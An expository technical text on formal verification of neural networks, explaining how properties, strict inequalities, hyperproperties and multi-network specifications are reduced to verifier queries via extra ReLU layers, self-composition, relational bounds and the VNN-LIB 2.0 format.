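The $i$-th entry of $Ay-b$ is positive exactly when the $i$-th inequality fails. The ReLU keeps the positive entries and replaces the others with zero. So $s$ is the total amount by which the outputs violate the inequalities that define the forbidden polyhedron, and it is zero only inside the polyhedron or on its boundary.

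Suppose the property is violated when $y_1\le 1$ and $y_1\le y_2$. This is a single alternative, with

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad b=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad s=\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1-y_2).$$

For the outputs $(0.5,\,0.8)$, both ReLU inputs are negative, so $s=0$ and the outputs are a violation. For $(1.2,\,0.9)$, $s=0.2+0.3=0.5$, so the outputs are safe.

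The DroNet property produces two queries, because the steering angle can be wrong in two directions. The alternatives are "$p\le 0.1$ and $\theta<-5$" and "$p\le 0.1$ and $\theta>5$". If we ignore the difference between $<$ and $\le$ for the moment, the two sums are

$$s_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(p-0.1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta+5),\qquad s_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(p-0.1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(5-\theta).$$

With $p=0.05$ and $\theta=8$, the first sum is 13 and the second is 0. The second query therefore exposes the violation.

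A longer condition can still need only one query. Shriver and colleagues also describe a classifier of clothing images that, whenever it labels an image as a coat, must score "pullover" at least as high as "sneaker". A violation means that "coat" has the highest score and "pullover" scores below "sneaker". With ten classes, this takes nine inequalities to compare "coat" with the other classes and one to compare "pullover" with "sneaker", all joined by "and". DNNV checks them in a single query, whose extra hidden layer has ten ReLUs.

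For verifiers that accept only robustness queries, DNNV gives the network two outputs, $s$ and a constant 0:

$$\begin{pmatrix}s\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&\cdots&1\\0&0&\cdots&0\end{pmatrix}h .$$

The network is now a classifier with two classes, "no violation" and "violation", and the query is whether the first output is always larger. *Property Reduction*, a page of DNNV's documentation, drops the comparison and requires $s>0$ directly for tools that accept bounds on an output.

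The robustness version depends on how a tool treats ties. Since $s$ is never negative, the constant 0 can equal but never exceed it, so every violation is a tie. A tool that resolves ties in favour of the first class would never find a violation. When Shriver and colleagues used TensorFuzz, a tool that tests networks on random inputs, they added an explicit check for whether the first output was at most the second.

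Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, in *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*, apply the reduction to adversarial attacks, which are fast searches for small input changes that make a classifier choose the wrong class. These attacks normally accept only robustness problems. The extra layers let them search for violations of other properties too, although they can never prove that none exist. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses their program, DNNF, in this way on networks trained on data from a larger system.

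Assuming linear inequalities excluded little of what researchers were checking at the time. Shriver and colleagues found that the algorithm fully covered 16 of 17 benchmarks. The exception was a property about how a cruise-control system behaves over time.

### Why the queries together are equivalent to the property

The queries give the right answer only if they fail exactly when the original property fails. For a single alternative $Ay\le b$, $s$ is the sum of the entries of $h$, which are never negative, so $s=0$ exactly when every entry is zero. Each entry is zero exactly when its inequality holds, so $s=0$ exactly when the outputs satisfy the whole alternative.

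Now let $s_1,\dots,s_m$ be the sums for all $m$ alternatives. The property fails at an input $x$ exactly when the outputs $N(x)$ satisfy at least one alternative, which means that at least one $s_i(x)$ is zero. It follows that

$$\text{the property holds}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s_i(x)>0\ \text{ for every } i \text{ and every allowed } x .$$

Shriver and colleagues prove the same statement in two lemmas and a theorem, and call the resulting set of queries "equivalid" with the original problem.

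To prove the property, the verifier must prove every query. If it proves nine of ten queries but runs out of time on the last, the property remains undecided. The extra layers do not change the input, so a counterexample to any query is also a counterexample to the original property, and one is enough to refute it. DNNV confirms the counterexample by running the network on it.

Contradictory alternatives don't make the rewriting incorrect. If one alternative requires both $y_1\le 0$ and $y_1\ge 1$, no output can satisfy it, so its sum is always positive. The verifier still has to prove that the sum is positive, unless a linear program discards the alternative in advance.

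### The sum and the signed maximum

The satisfaction function from Bunel and colleagues gives the same verdict as DNNV's sum but contains more information. For the example with $y_1\le 1$ and $y_1\le y_2$, it is

$$v=\max(y_1-1,\;y_1-y_2),$$

and the outputs are a violation exactly when $v\le 0$. The two forms compare as follows:

| Outputs $(y_1,y_2)$ | Sum $s$ | Signed maximum $v$ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
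| $(0.1,\,0.9)$ | 0 | −0.8 | Violation |
| $(0.5,\,0.8)$ | 0 | −0.3 | Violation |
| $(1.2,\,1.5)$ | 0.2 | 0.2 | Safe |
| $(1.2,\,0.9)$ | 0.5 | 0.3 | Safe |

On safe outputs, with $k$ inequalities, $s$ is at least $v$ and at most $k$ times $v$. On violations, $v$ measures how deep inside the forbidden region the outputs lie, while $s$ is always zero.

This flatness matters if the user wants to find the worst violation, not just whether one exists. The slope of $s$ is zero inside the forbidden region, so a search that follows it may return a counterexample just inside the edge. Slightly different rounding on another machine could make that counterexample disappear. A search that minimises $v$ can continue to a clearer violation.

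The depth depends on how the user writes the inequalities. Multiplying one of them by 10 leaves its meaning unchanged but makes its margin ten times as large. In the DroNet example, $v$ mixes a probability with an angle in degrees. With $p=0.05$ and $\theta=8$, the satisfaction function was $-0.05$, which looks like a near miss although the angle is 3 degrees outside its limit. To compare depths, a user would first need to scale the inequalities to comparable units.

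The costs also differ slightly. In the two-inequality example, the signed maximum needs only one ReLU, because

$$v=y_1-y_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(y_2-1),$$

while the sum needs two. In general, a tournament for the maximum uses one ReLU fewer than the sum. But it needs several layers for a long condition, whereas the sum always fits in one hidden layer after the original output. That makes the sum convenient for verifiers that accept only plain chains.

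### Strict inequalities

Negation turns $\ge$ into $<$, so the condition for violating a property usually contains a strict inequality even if the property itself doesn't. Neither form of the extra layers can represent every condition with strict inequalities exactly over the real numbers.

The DroNet property shows why. With $\theta=8$, the outputs are acceptable whenever $p>0.1$ and unacceptable at $p=0.1$. A satisfaction function must be at least zero for every $p$ above $0.1$. Networks of affine maps and ReLUs are continuous, so the function is also at least zero at $p=0.1$, where it should be negative. For example, $f=\max(0,-3)=0$ there. Requiring $f>0$ instead would fix this case but wrongly reject $p=0.05$ and $\theta=5$, where the outputs are acceptable and $f$ is again zero.

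DNNV avoids the problem by replacing $a\cdot y<b$ with $a\cdot y\le b'$, where $b'$ is the largest number below $b$ that the computer can store. In single precision, the number format of most network files, $y<1$ becomes roughly $y\le 0.99999994$. No storable number lies between the two limits, so the conditions agree on every value that the computer can store. Shriver and colleagues state that this replacement assumes a finite set of numbers and does not hold for the real numbers.

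Many verifiers, however, reason about real numbers. For them, an output of $0.99999997$ satisfies $y<1$ but not the replacement. A proof that no output satisfies the replacement therefore doesn't fully prove that no output satisfies $y<1$, although the gap is tiny and hardly matters in practice.

Comparing two outputs involves an even smaller number. The clothing example contains the condition "pullover scores below sneaker", or $y_2-y_7<0$, and the largest single-precision number below zero is about $-1.4\times10^{-45}$. On hardware that rounds such tiny numbers to zero, a tie between the two scores would count as a violation.

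A simpler option is to replace $<$ by $\le$ and leave the constant unchanged. This slightly enlarges the set of violations, so every proof remains valid, but a property that holds only with equality now appears to fail. Bunel and colleagues effectively do this by treating a final output of at most zero as a counterexample, even when the property allows exactly zero. DNNV's documentation also gives the DroNet neuron a bias of exactly 5, presumably for simplicity, so a steering angle of exactly $-5$ counts as a violation although the property permits it.

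### How the number of queries grows

Separate queries for separate alternatives can become a problem, because disjunctive normal form may be much longer than the original formula. Suppose a property says that at least one of $n$ pairs of inequalities holds:

$$(P_1\text{ and }Q_1)\ \text{or}\ (P_2\text{ and }Q_2)\ \text{or}\ \dots\ \text{or}\ (P_n\text{ and }Q_n).$$

Suppose a property requires both constraints to hold in at least one of $n$ pairs. A violation must break every pair, and it can break each one in two ways. That gives $2^n$ alternatives, so ten pairs lead to 1,024 queries. The satisfaction function for the same ten pairs is a maximum of ten minima, which needs ten ReLUs for the minima and nine for the maximum, all in one query.

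Even when the number of alternatives is modest, it can depend on the wording. Some ACAS Xu properties accept any of several advisories. Suppose advisories 0 and 1 are both acceptable, and recall that the smallest output wins. One way to write this is "output 0 is smaller than each of the other four, or output 1 is smaller than each of the other four". Its negation has $4\times4=16$ alternatives. Another way is

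$$\min(y_0,y_1)<\min(y_2,y_3,y_4),$$

whose negation has only three, one for each unacceptable advisory that could win. The two versions differ when outputs 0 and 1 tie below all the others. The first version counts that as a violation and the second does not. Since both advisories are acceptable, the shorter version is also closer to what the user means.

According to Bunel and colleagues, the main advantage of their layers is that one procedure can handle a property with several "or"s, which earlier work had split into separate queries. They add that the conversion does not make the problem easier. In the combined query, the verifier analyses the network once but must also deal with the ReLUs that choose between the alternatives. With separate queries, it may repeat much of the work on the network for each alternative, but each query is simpler, several machines can work on them at the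 same time, and the first counterexample ends the whole search.

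## How can conditions on inputs, repeated runs and several networks be built into one network?

Extra layers can go in front of a network as well as behind it. The layers in front turn a box of freely chosen numbers into the inputs that the specification is about. Together with a second copy of the network and a few layers at the end, they can express the ACAS Xu requirement that a nearer intruder must never raise the output for a given turn, which the original VNN-LIB could not express.

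### Physical units and normalised inputs

Networks usually receive each measured quantity $x_i$ in the normalised form $(x_i-\mu_i)/r_i$, where the mean $\mu_i$ and the range $r_i$ are constants from the training data. One ACAS Xu property requires the output for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 when an intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at 60 feet per second or less, while the own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. Alberti and colleagues point out that Marabou's version of the property contains different numbers because it uses normalised values. With a mean of 650 and a range of 1,100, for example, a speed of 1,145 becomes 0.45.

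A verifier cannot detect a mistake in this conversion. Researchers call the difference between what the user means and what the verifier checks the "embedding gap". One way to close it here is to add the normalisation to the network as a first layer, so that the query can use feet and feet per second. The new layer is affine, so it can be merged with the next one, much as batch normalisation can be merged with the layer before it.

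An added last layer can likewise convert normalized outputs back to their original scale. For the ACAS Xu outputs, Alberti and colleagues use a mean of about 7.52 and a range of about 373.95, so this layer computes $373.95\,\hat y+7.52$ from the network's output $\hat y$. Without it, the limit of 1,500 would have to appear in the query as about 3.991.

Normalisation rescales each input separately, so a box in physical units is still a box afterwards. The extra layer saves the user a conversion, but it does not allow any new specifications. That changes when the layer mixes its inputs, as with the shared rotation of radio symbols. Suppose a network $f$ has two inputs, and the user wants to describe them with two other numbers $a_0$ and $a_1$, both between 0 and 1:

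$$\begin{pmatrix}x_0\\x_1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}a_0\\a_1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The allowed inputs of $f$ now form a tilted square. The smallest box around it, with $x_0$ between 0 and 2 and $x_1$ between $-1$ and 1, has twice the area. It contains points outside the square, such as $(0,1)$, which would require $a_1=-0.5$. A verifier that accepts only boxes might find a violation at such a point, which the user never asked about. If the matrix is placed in front of $f$ as a layer, the query's inputs become $a_0$ and $a_1$, whose allowed values form a box exactly.

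### Solving for the user's variables instead

A compiler can also leave the network alone and rewrite the condition. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, do this for Vehicle, a language for writing specifications of neural networks. They distinguish user variables, such as $a_0$ and $a_1$, from network variables, which are the network's actual inputs and outputs. A VNN-LIB file may mention only network variables, so the compiler solves the equations above:

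$$a_0=\tfrac12(x_0+x_1),\qquad a_1=\tfrac12(x_0-x_1).$$

The condition $0\le a_0\le 1$ then becomes $0\le\tfrac12(x_0+x_1)\le1$. Unlike adding a layer, this lets the user verify the same network file that will run in the product, but the verifier has to support inequalities that relate inputs to each other.

The two methods also cover different specifications. If the network has a single input $x=a_0+a_1$, the layer $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}$ computes it from $a_0$ and $a_1$. Daggitt and colleagues' algorithm can replace $a_0$ by $x-a_1$, but then no equation is left to determine $a_1$, and the compiler stops with an error. But the compiler can use any algebraic solver, and one that solves quadratic equations would allow quadratic transformations of the user's variables, which affine maps and ReLU can't reproduce.

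The algebraic method can be slow, because eliminating $n$ variables one by one can take on the order of $n^3$ steps, and even a small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. Daggitt and colleagues therefore treat a whole image as one variable and break it up only if they must. Their compiler turned all ten ACAS Xu properties into 42 queries in about half a second. For robustness and monotonicity, compile time grew in proportion to the number of inputs, which they varied from 100 to 6,000. When they forced the compiler to work pixel by pixel, compiling robustness specifications quickly became impractical. These times exclude verification.

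Neither method can handle requirements that combine "for every" with "there is", such as "for every image there is a brightness setting at which the label is correct". A verifier can only search for one input that breaks a condition. Vehicle's compiler rejects such specifications.

### Comparing several runs

A requirement that relates several runs of a network is a hyperproperty. Boetius and Leue reduce a hyperproperty to an ordinary query with two auxiliary networks, both built by hand. The first, $I$, takes a point $w$ from a box and generates the inputs $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(v)}$ that the specification compares. Each input goes through its own copy of the network $N$. The second auxiliary network, $S$, receives all the inputs and outputs and returns one number that is at least zero exactly when the requirement holds for this group of runs. The combined network is

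$$N'(w)=S\bigl(x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(v)},\,N(x^{(1)}),\dots,N(x^{(v)})\bigr),\qquad (x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(v)})=I(w),$$

and the hyperproperty holds exactly when $N'(w)\ge0$ for every $w$ in the box. This technique is self-composition.

The copies need no new operations. If $N(x)=W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$, the difference between two runs is

$$N(x)-N(x')=\begin{pmatrix}W_2&-W_2\end{pmatrix}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\begin{pmatrix}W_1&0\\0&W_1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x\\x'\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}b_1\\b_1\end{pmatrix}\right),$$

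which is again a chain of affine maps and one ReLU layer. The number of ReLUs doubles. So does each side of the weight matrix, which means that a tool that stores the zeros needs four times the space for it.

The following table gives the two auxiliary networks for four requirements. $X$ is the box of all inputs that can occur, and the maximum norm $\lVert v\rVert_\infty$ is the largest absolute value among the entries of $v$.

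| Requirement | Free numbers $w$ | Generated inputs | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity: lowering the first input never raises output $k$ | Two values $p,q$ for the first input, one value for each other input, together $s$ | $x=(\max(p,q),\,s)$ and $x'=(\min(p,q),\,s)$ | $N(x)_k-N(x')_k$ |
| Global robustness: inputs at most $\delta$ apart give outputs at most $\varepsilon$ apart | $x$ in $X$ and a shift $\tau$ with entries from $-\delta$ to $\delta$ | $x$ and $x'=\mathrm{clip}(x+\tau)$ | $\varepsilon-\lVert N(x)-N(x')\rVert_\infty$ |
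| Lipschitz continuity: outputs differ by at most $K$ times the distance between the inputs | $x$ and $x'$ in $X$ | $x$ and $x'$ | $K\lVert x-x'\rVert_\infty-\lVert N(x)-N(x')\rVert_\infty$ |
| Dependency fairness: a sensitive attribute with $A$ possible values never affects the class | $x$ in $X$ | $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(A)}$, where $x^{(a)}$ is $x$ with the attribute set to $a$ | $\max_j\min_{a,\,l\ne j}\bigl(N(x^{(a)})_j-N(x^{(a)})_l\bigr)$ |

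**Monotonicity.** When the first input is the distance to the intruder, the first row is the ACAS Xu requirement. One ReLU is enough to sort the two distances, because it can be used to compute both their maximum and their minimum, as in the median network. The combined network has $2\times300+1=601$ ReLUs.

The row differs from Boetius and Leue's formula, which sorts the two values of the chosen input but lets all the other inputs vary independently between the runs. Their formula is too strict, because only networks whose output ignores every input except the chosen one could satisfy it. For example, lowering $x_1$ alone always lowers the output of $N(x_1,x_2)=x_1+x_2$. But between $(1,0)$ and $(0,5)$ the first input falls while the output rises from 1 to 5, so this network would violate the printed formula. The row in the table solves the problem by using the same values for the remaining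 inputs in both runs.

**Global robustness.** Local robustness fixes one image and its label. The same condition can't be imposed on all images, because a chain of small steps connects any two images, and if no small step may change the label, every image must have the same one. Boetius and Leue give two alternatives. The one in the table limits how far the outputs can move and ignores labels. The other, taken from Leino and co-authors, gives the classifier an extra class that means "not robust here". Two nearby inputs must receive the same label unless the classifier puts at least one of them in the extra class.

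The input network needs clipping because $x+\tau$ can leave the box $X$. Since $x$ lies in $X$, clipping never moves $x+\tau$ further from $x$, so the two points in every generated pair are at most $\delta$ apart. Every pair of points $x, x'$ in $X$ that are at most $\delta$ apart can be generated by setting $\tau=x'-x$. For one coordinate with limits $l$ and $u$, the correct clipping formula is $\min(\max(x,l),u)$. Boetius and Leue's text swaps the two limits, and its formula $\max(\min(x,l),u)$ always returns $u$.

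Clipping takes two ReLUs per input, or 1,568 for a digit image, and all of them are unstable when the query covers the whole of $X$. A user can avoid this by leaving out the clipping. The query then also includes pairs whose second point lies slightly outside $X$, so a proof remains valid but a counterexample may be irrelevant.

For **Lipschitz continuity**, $S$ depends on the inputs as well as the outputs, so the inputs have to bypass the copies of $N$ or pass through all their layers. Some verifiers accept such conditions directly. *PEREGRINN* (Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) defines the verification problem with convex constraints on the input and output together, though for a single run.

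For Lipschitz continuity and monotonicity, the combined network's minimum is never positive, because both runs give the same output when $x=x'$, which makes $S$ exactly zero. A tool that requires a strictly positive result would therefore reject every network. Even a tool that accepts zero has to find a lower bound with no slack, unless it can settle all the cases exactly. Requiring $S\ge-0.001$ instead allows a slightly loose bound but slightly weakens the guarantee.

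**Dependency fairness.** Setting the attribute to a fixed value is an affine map, so this input network has no ReLUs. $S$ is a maximum of minima, the form that the previous section used for "or" and "and". With two classes, let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the amounts by which the first class leads for two values of the attribute. Then

$$S=\max\bigl(\min(m_1,m_2),\;\min(-m_1,-m_2)\bigr).$$

Leads of $0.4$ and $0.1$ give $S=0.1$, and both people receive the first class. Leads of $0.4$ and $-0.2$ give $S=-0.2$, which is negative because the attribute changed the decision. Boetius and Leue's formula also compares each class with itself. This adds a zero to every minimum, so $S$ still has the right sign but no longer measures the size of the margin.

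In this construction, an attribute with ten values needs ten copies of the network. A user could instead run nine queries, each using two copies to compare the first value with one of the others, which is equivalent except when scores tie. Boetius and Leue themselves consider the criterion too simple. A network that never receives the attribute satisfies it automatically, and withholding the attribute is known not to be enough for fairness in practice.

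Their paper leaves all experiments to future work. They are optimistic because specialised tools have verified global robustness and fairness since 2017, when researchers found global robustness infeasible to verify with existing tools. They suggest α,β-CROWN for their combined networks because it accepts arbitrary graphs, but it may not produce useful bounds on these networks.

### Why separate bounds on the copies are loose

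The difficulty already appears with a single neuron. Let $N(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ with $x$ between $-1$ and $1$. The property to verify is that if a second input $x'$ in the same interval differs from $x$ by at most $0.1$, the outputs differ by at most $0.2$. This property holds because the slope of $N$ is never more than 2.

Interval arithmetic bounds each copy separately. Both outputs lie between 0 and 2, so this only proves that they differ by at most 2, which is ten times the true limit.

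Linear relaxation does better, but not well enough. The triangle for each copy gives $N(x')\le x'+1$ and $N(x)\ge x$, and therefore

$$N(x')-N(x)\;\le\;x'-x+1\;\le\;1.1.$$

The inputs cancel almost completely, leaving the error of the relaxation. At $x=0$ and $x'=0.1$, the relaxation allows the first copy to output 0 while the second outputs $1.1$, because the two triangles don't encode that the copies apply the same function to nearly the same number. No other choice of slopes gives a tighter bound, since even a linear program with both full triangles returns $1.1$.

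Case splitting proves the property. If both ReLUs are on, the outputs differ by $2(x'-x)$, and if both are off, they are equal. If only one is on, its input is at most $0.2$, because the other copy's input is negative and at most $0.2$ away. This takes up to four cases for one neuron of the original network. Two copies of an ACAS Xu network have $2^{600}$ sign patterns, compared with $2^{300}$ for one copy.

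A relational verifier avoids most of this by keeping track of the differences themselves. Let $\Delta z=z'-z$ be the difference between the inputs of corresponding ReLUs, and $\Delta h=h'-h$ the difference between their outputs. An affine layer multiplies differences by its matrix, and its constant vector cancels. ReLU never reverses or enlarges a difference, so

$$\min(0,\Delta z)\;\le\;\Delta h\;\le\;\max(0,\Delta z).$$

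In the example, $\Delta z=2(x'-x)$ lies between $-0.2$ and $0.2$. So does $\Delta h$, which proves the property in one step without any splitting.

In a deeper network, the verifier replaces these bounds with straight lines. If $\Delta z$ lies between $L<0$ and $U>0$, then

$$\frac{L\,(U-\Delta z)}{U-L}\;\le\;\Delta h\;\le\;\frac{U\,(\Delta z-L)}{U-L}.$$

RaVeN, a relational verifier by Banerjee, Xu and Singh, passes bounds of this kind from layer to layer. It also uses bounds on the separate copies. For instance, if both inputs to a pair of ReLUs are certainly negative, both outputs are zero and so is their difference.

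### Branch and bound on differences

The straight-line bounds are loose around $\Delta z=0$, where the true difference is zero but the bounds allow other values. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this error by splitting on the sign of $\Delta z$. Its program, SABRE, first runs RaVeN. If that fails, SABRE chooses a difference to split on by estimating how much each possible split would tighten the final bound. It then creates one subproblem with $\Delta z\ge0$ and another with $\Delta z\le0$, and bounds both with linear programs. In a tiny example network, splitting on one ordinary ReLU bounded the output difference between $-0.15$ and $0.15$, while splitting on a difference narrowed the range to between $-0.067$ and $0.15$.

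Unlike ordinary case splitting, this method is incomplete. Ordinary splitting fixes the sign of a ReLU's input, which makes the ReLU affine. But $\Delta z\ge0$ only implies $0\le\Delta h\le\Delta z$, so $\Delta h$ can still take a range of values. SABRE can therefore split on every difference without reaching an answer.

Fukuda and colleagues tested it on 817 global robustness queries. The table shows how many RaVeN solved alone and how many of the remaining queries each kind of splitting solved within the time limit.

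| Networks | Queries | RaVeN alone | Added by splitting on single neurons | Added by splitting on differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 12 | 67 |
| Digits, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 23 | 54 |
| Digits, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 6 | 27 |
| Small colour images | 158 | 10 | 28 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 9 | 24 | 33 |
| Total | 817 | 115 | 93 | 204 |

Splitting on differences more than doubled the number of additional solutions. Much of the gain comes from choosing the right difference, since choosing at random added only 116 solutions. Still, RaVeN and SABRE together solved 319 queries and left 61% unsolved, even though the time limits ranged from 7 minutes to 2 hours and every network had fewer than 10,000 neurons.

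The exception in the table is the network for small colour images. When the two inputs could differ by at most 1/256 per pixel, splitting on single neurons added 16 solutions and splitting on differences added 5. At 3/256, splitting on single neurons added 4 and splitting on differences added 8. Fukuda and colleagues attribute this to the network's many unstable neurons and to splitting on a difference achieving little when its range is already narrow. They leave combining the two kinds of split to future work.

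The "global" queries for ACAS Xu cover the operating ranges from the original benchmark, but for images, both inputs must lie in a small box around one chosen image. For digits and small colour images, this box extends at most 12/256 per pixel in each direction. Such a query compares arbitrary pairs of images inside the box, which local robustness does not, but it doesn't cover images outside the box.

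The experiments compare SABRE with RaVeN and with other ways of splitting, but not with a general verifier such as α,β-CROWN on a self-composed network, so Boetius and Leue's question also remains open.

### Merging different networks

A combined network can contain different networks as well as copies of the same one. To check that a compressed network stays close to the original, for example, a user can feed the same input to both and subtract one output from the other. Alberti and colleagues give a specification of this kind for two networks with five inputs between 0 and 1, whose first outputs may differ by at most 0.125. Another of their specifications feeds the output of one network into the next.

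Their platform, CAISAR, builds the combined network automatically. The user writes a formula, and CAISAR looks for parts of it that VNN-LIB can't express, starting with the outermost. If it can translate such a part into graph nodes, it adds them to a new network and replaces the part in the formula with that network's output. Alberti and colleagues demonstrate this with the condition

$$\mathrm{nn}_2\bigl(\mathrm{nn}_1(x_1),\,x_1+\epsilon\bigr)+\mathrm{nn}_1(x_0)>0,$$

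where $x_0$, $x_1$ and $\epsilon$ each have an upper and a lower limit. It uses one network twice, passes its output to another network and does arithmetic on an input. CAISAR turns the whole left-hand side into a third network:

1. Three `Gather` nodes take $x_0$, $x_1$ and $\epsilon$ from a single input vector.
2. An `Add` node computes $x_1+\epsilon$.
3. One copy of $\mathrm{nn}_1$ processes $x_0$ and another processes $x_1$.
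4. A `Concat` node joins $\mathrm{nn}_1(x_1)$ and $x_1+\epsilon$ into the input for $\mathrm{nn}_2$.
5. A final `Add` node computes the sum.

The remaining query, $\mathrm{nn}_3(x_0,x_1,\epsilon)>0$, has one network, a box and one inequality. For a concrete case, let $\mathrm{nn}_1(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ and $\mathrm{nn}_2(a,b)=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$. Then

$$\mathrm{nn}_3(x_0,x_1,\epsilon)=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1)-x_1-\epsilon\bigr)+\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_0).$$

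At $x_0=0.5$, $x_1=0.3$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, this is $0.2+1=1.2$. CAISAR adds only affine operations here. A `Gather` node with a fixed position multiplies by a row such as $\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$, and `Concat` is a sum of affine maps, as in REDNet. So if the original networks use only affine maps and ReLU, the merged network does too.

CAISAR handles normalisation in the same way, by moving the user's formula for it into the network, but it only does this for simple arithmetic. ONNX has an `If` operator for choosing between two computations, but few verifiers support it, and replacing it would mean splitting the formula into more queries. The merged network can take longer to verify, because CAISAR breaks the input into single numbers and adds small nodes for each, while verifiers work fastest on large arrays. Alberti and colleagues leave open how much of a specification should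 go into the network.

The examples above show that CAISAR's specifications are no longer limited to one application of one network, the limit that Daggitt and colleagues report. Their objections to merging still apply to CAISAR, though. The merged file is not the one that will run in the product, and the verifier can no longer easily share information between copies. For example, if two copies receive inputs from the same box, the verifier may compute the same bounds twice.

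### What VNN-LIB 2.0 allows directly

In version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, a query declares each network, names its inputs and outputs, and then states conditions on all of them. The ACAS Xu requirement looks like this, without the version line and the limits of the box:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  x float32 [5])
  (declare-output y float32 [5]))
(declare-network g (equal-to f)
  (declare-input  u float32 [5])
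  (declare-output v float32 [5]))
(assert (<= u[0] x[0]))
(assert (== u[1] x[1]))
(assert (== u[2] x[2]))
(assert (== u[3] x[3]))
(assert (== u[4] x[4]))
(assert (> v[4] y[4]))
```

The first five assertions describe two encounters that differ only in the distance, with `u` at least as near as `x`. The last describes a violation, in which the nearer intruder raises the output. The query needs no sorting and no subtraction layer. The keyword `equal-to` declares that `g` is the same network as `f`, so a verifier with relational methods can use them. Another keyword, `isomorphic-to`, declares that a network has the same structure as another one.

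The other requirements in the table also fit the format. For global robustness, the file constrains both inputs to lie in $X$ and each pair of entries to differ by at most $\delta$, so clipping is unnecessary. Lipschitz continuity is violated when some output rises or falls by more than $K$ times the change in every input. For ACAS Xu, this condition is an "or" of ten alternatives, each with ten linear comparisons. To connect two networks in series, the user can require the inputs of the second to equal the outputs of the first.

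The conditions on `u` and `x` do not form a box, so a tool that accepts only boxes still needs the input network from the table. Version 2.0 of the format still has no user variables. Everything in an assertion is a number or belongs to a declared network, so Vehicle's compiler has to solve for the user variables. Version 2.0 allows networks with several inputs and outputs, but Vehicle limits each network to one input node and one output node, according to its documentation.

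Conditions can also refer to values inside a network. `declare-hidden` names the output of an intermediate node, which a user would otherwise have to turn into an extra network output. By contrast, Roy and colleagues made input and output declarations independent of names inside the ONNX file, so that a query remains valid when someone exports the network again and the names change.

The original format also gave users no way to say whether they meant rounded numbers or real ones, which the type `float32` in the declarations addresses. Roy and colleagues define what a query means for the number types that ONNX provides, and show how to derive a version for real numbers.

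Defining the meaning of a query was difficult because it depends on the meaning of the network file, and ONNX has no formal definition of what its operators compute. A working group has been preparing one for a subset of ONNX since 2024, but had not announced a release date when Roy and colleagues wrote. Roy and colleagues therefore list what VNN-LIB needs from any network format, such as its number types and the function that each node computes, and define the query language in terms of that list. When ONNX changes, only the description of ONNX has to change. They also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a proof language like Lean, so that developers can use it to prove their own tools correct. If a query involves several networks whose files use different versions of the ONNX operator set, the verifier should reject it.

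Automatically generated queries can contain unnecessary copies of a network. "$f(a)>0$ and $f(a)<1$" mentions $f$ twice, so a simple translation would declare two networks, which could make verification exponentially slower. Comparing formulas as text would miss duplicates like those in "$f(u)>0$ and $f(v)<1$ and $u=v$", where the two applications look different but always receive the same input. Daggitt and colleagues therefore wait until the compiler has eliminated all user variables, then group the network inputs that the remaining equations force to be equal and keep one copy of the network for each group.

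## What can be done when a function is not piecewise linear?

Functions that curve or jump cannot be rewritten exactly. Products of two unknowns, Euclidean distances, sigmoid, softmax and most equations of motion are curved. A step function jumps, and so does the label that a classifier assigns, because a tiny change to an image can switch the label from "coat" to "pullover".

Some specifications contain a non-piecewise-linear function but can be rewritten without it. For the others, a user can enclose the function between piecewise-linear bounds or choose a verifier that bounds it directly.

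### Labels and confidence as comparisons of scores

The label changes discontinuously, but the condition "the label is $l$" can be written as linear inequalities on the scores, $y_l\ge y_j$ for every other class $j$. Alberti and colleagues define local robustness as equality of labels, $f(x)=f(x')$, but their example specification for two networks in series compares scores in this way.

When a specification compares two runs, neither label is known in advance. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, therefore run a separate query for each label $i$. It looks for two inputs with

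$$\max(y)-y_i=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max(y')-y'_i\neq0 ,$$

so that the first run has label $i$ and the second does not. Marabou, their verifier, has no "not equal", so they test "less than" and "greater than" separately. The "less than" test is unnecessary, because a maximum is never smaller than one of its entries.

Many classifiers end in softmax, which turns scores $z_1,\dots,z_n$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

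$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1}+\dots+e^{z_n}} .$$

Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so a condition on the label alone can ignore it. A condition on the confidence, which is the largest of these numbers, can't. With two classes, however, the first softmax output is the sigmoid of $z_1-z_2$. Sigmoid always increases, so for a threshold $\kappa$ between 0 and 1,

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_1>\kappa\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad z_1-z_2>\log\frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa}.$$

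A confidence above $0.75$ means a lead of more than $\log 3\approx1.10$. The condition is linear again, and nobody has to approximate the sigmoid.

A conditional such as "if $c\ge0$ then $a$, else $b$" is continuous when both branches agree at the threshold. If the branches are also affine, the user can rewrite the conditional exactly. If the branches disagree at the threshold and $c$ depends only on the inputs, the user can run one query for each branch.

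### Enclosing a curve between two bounds

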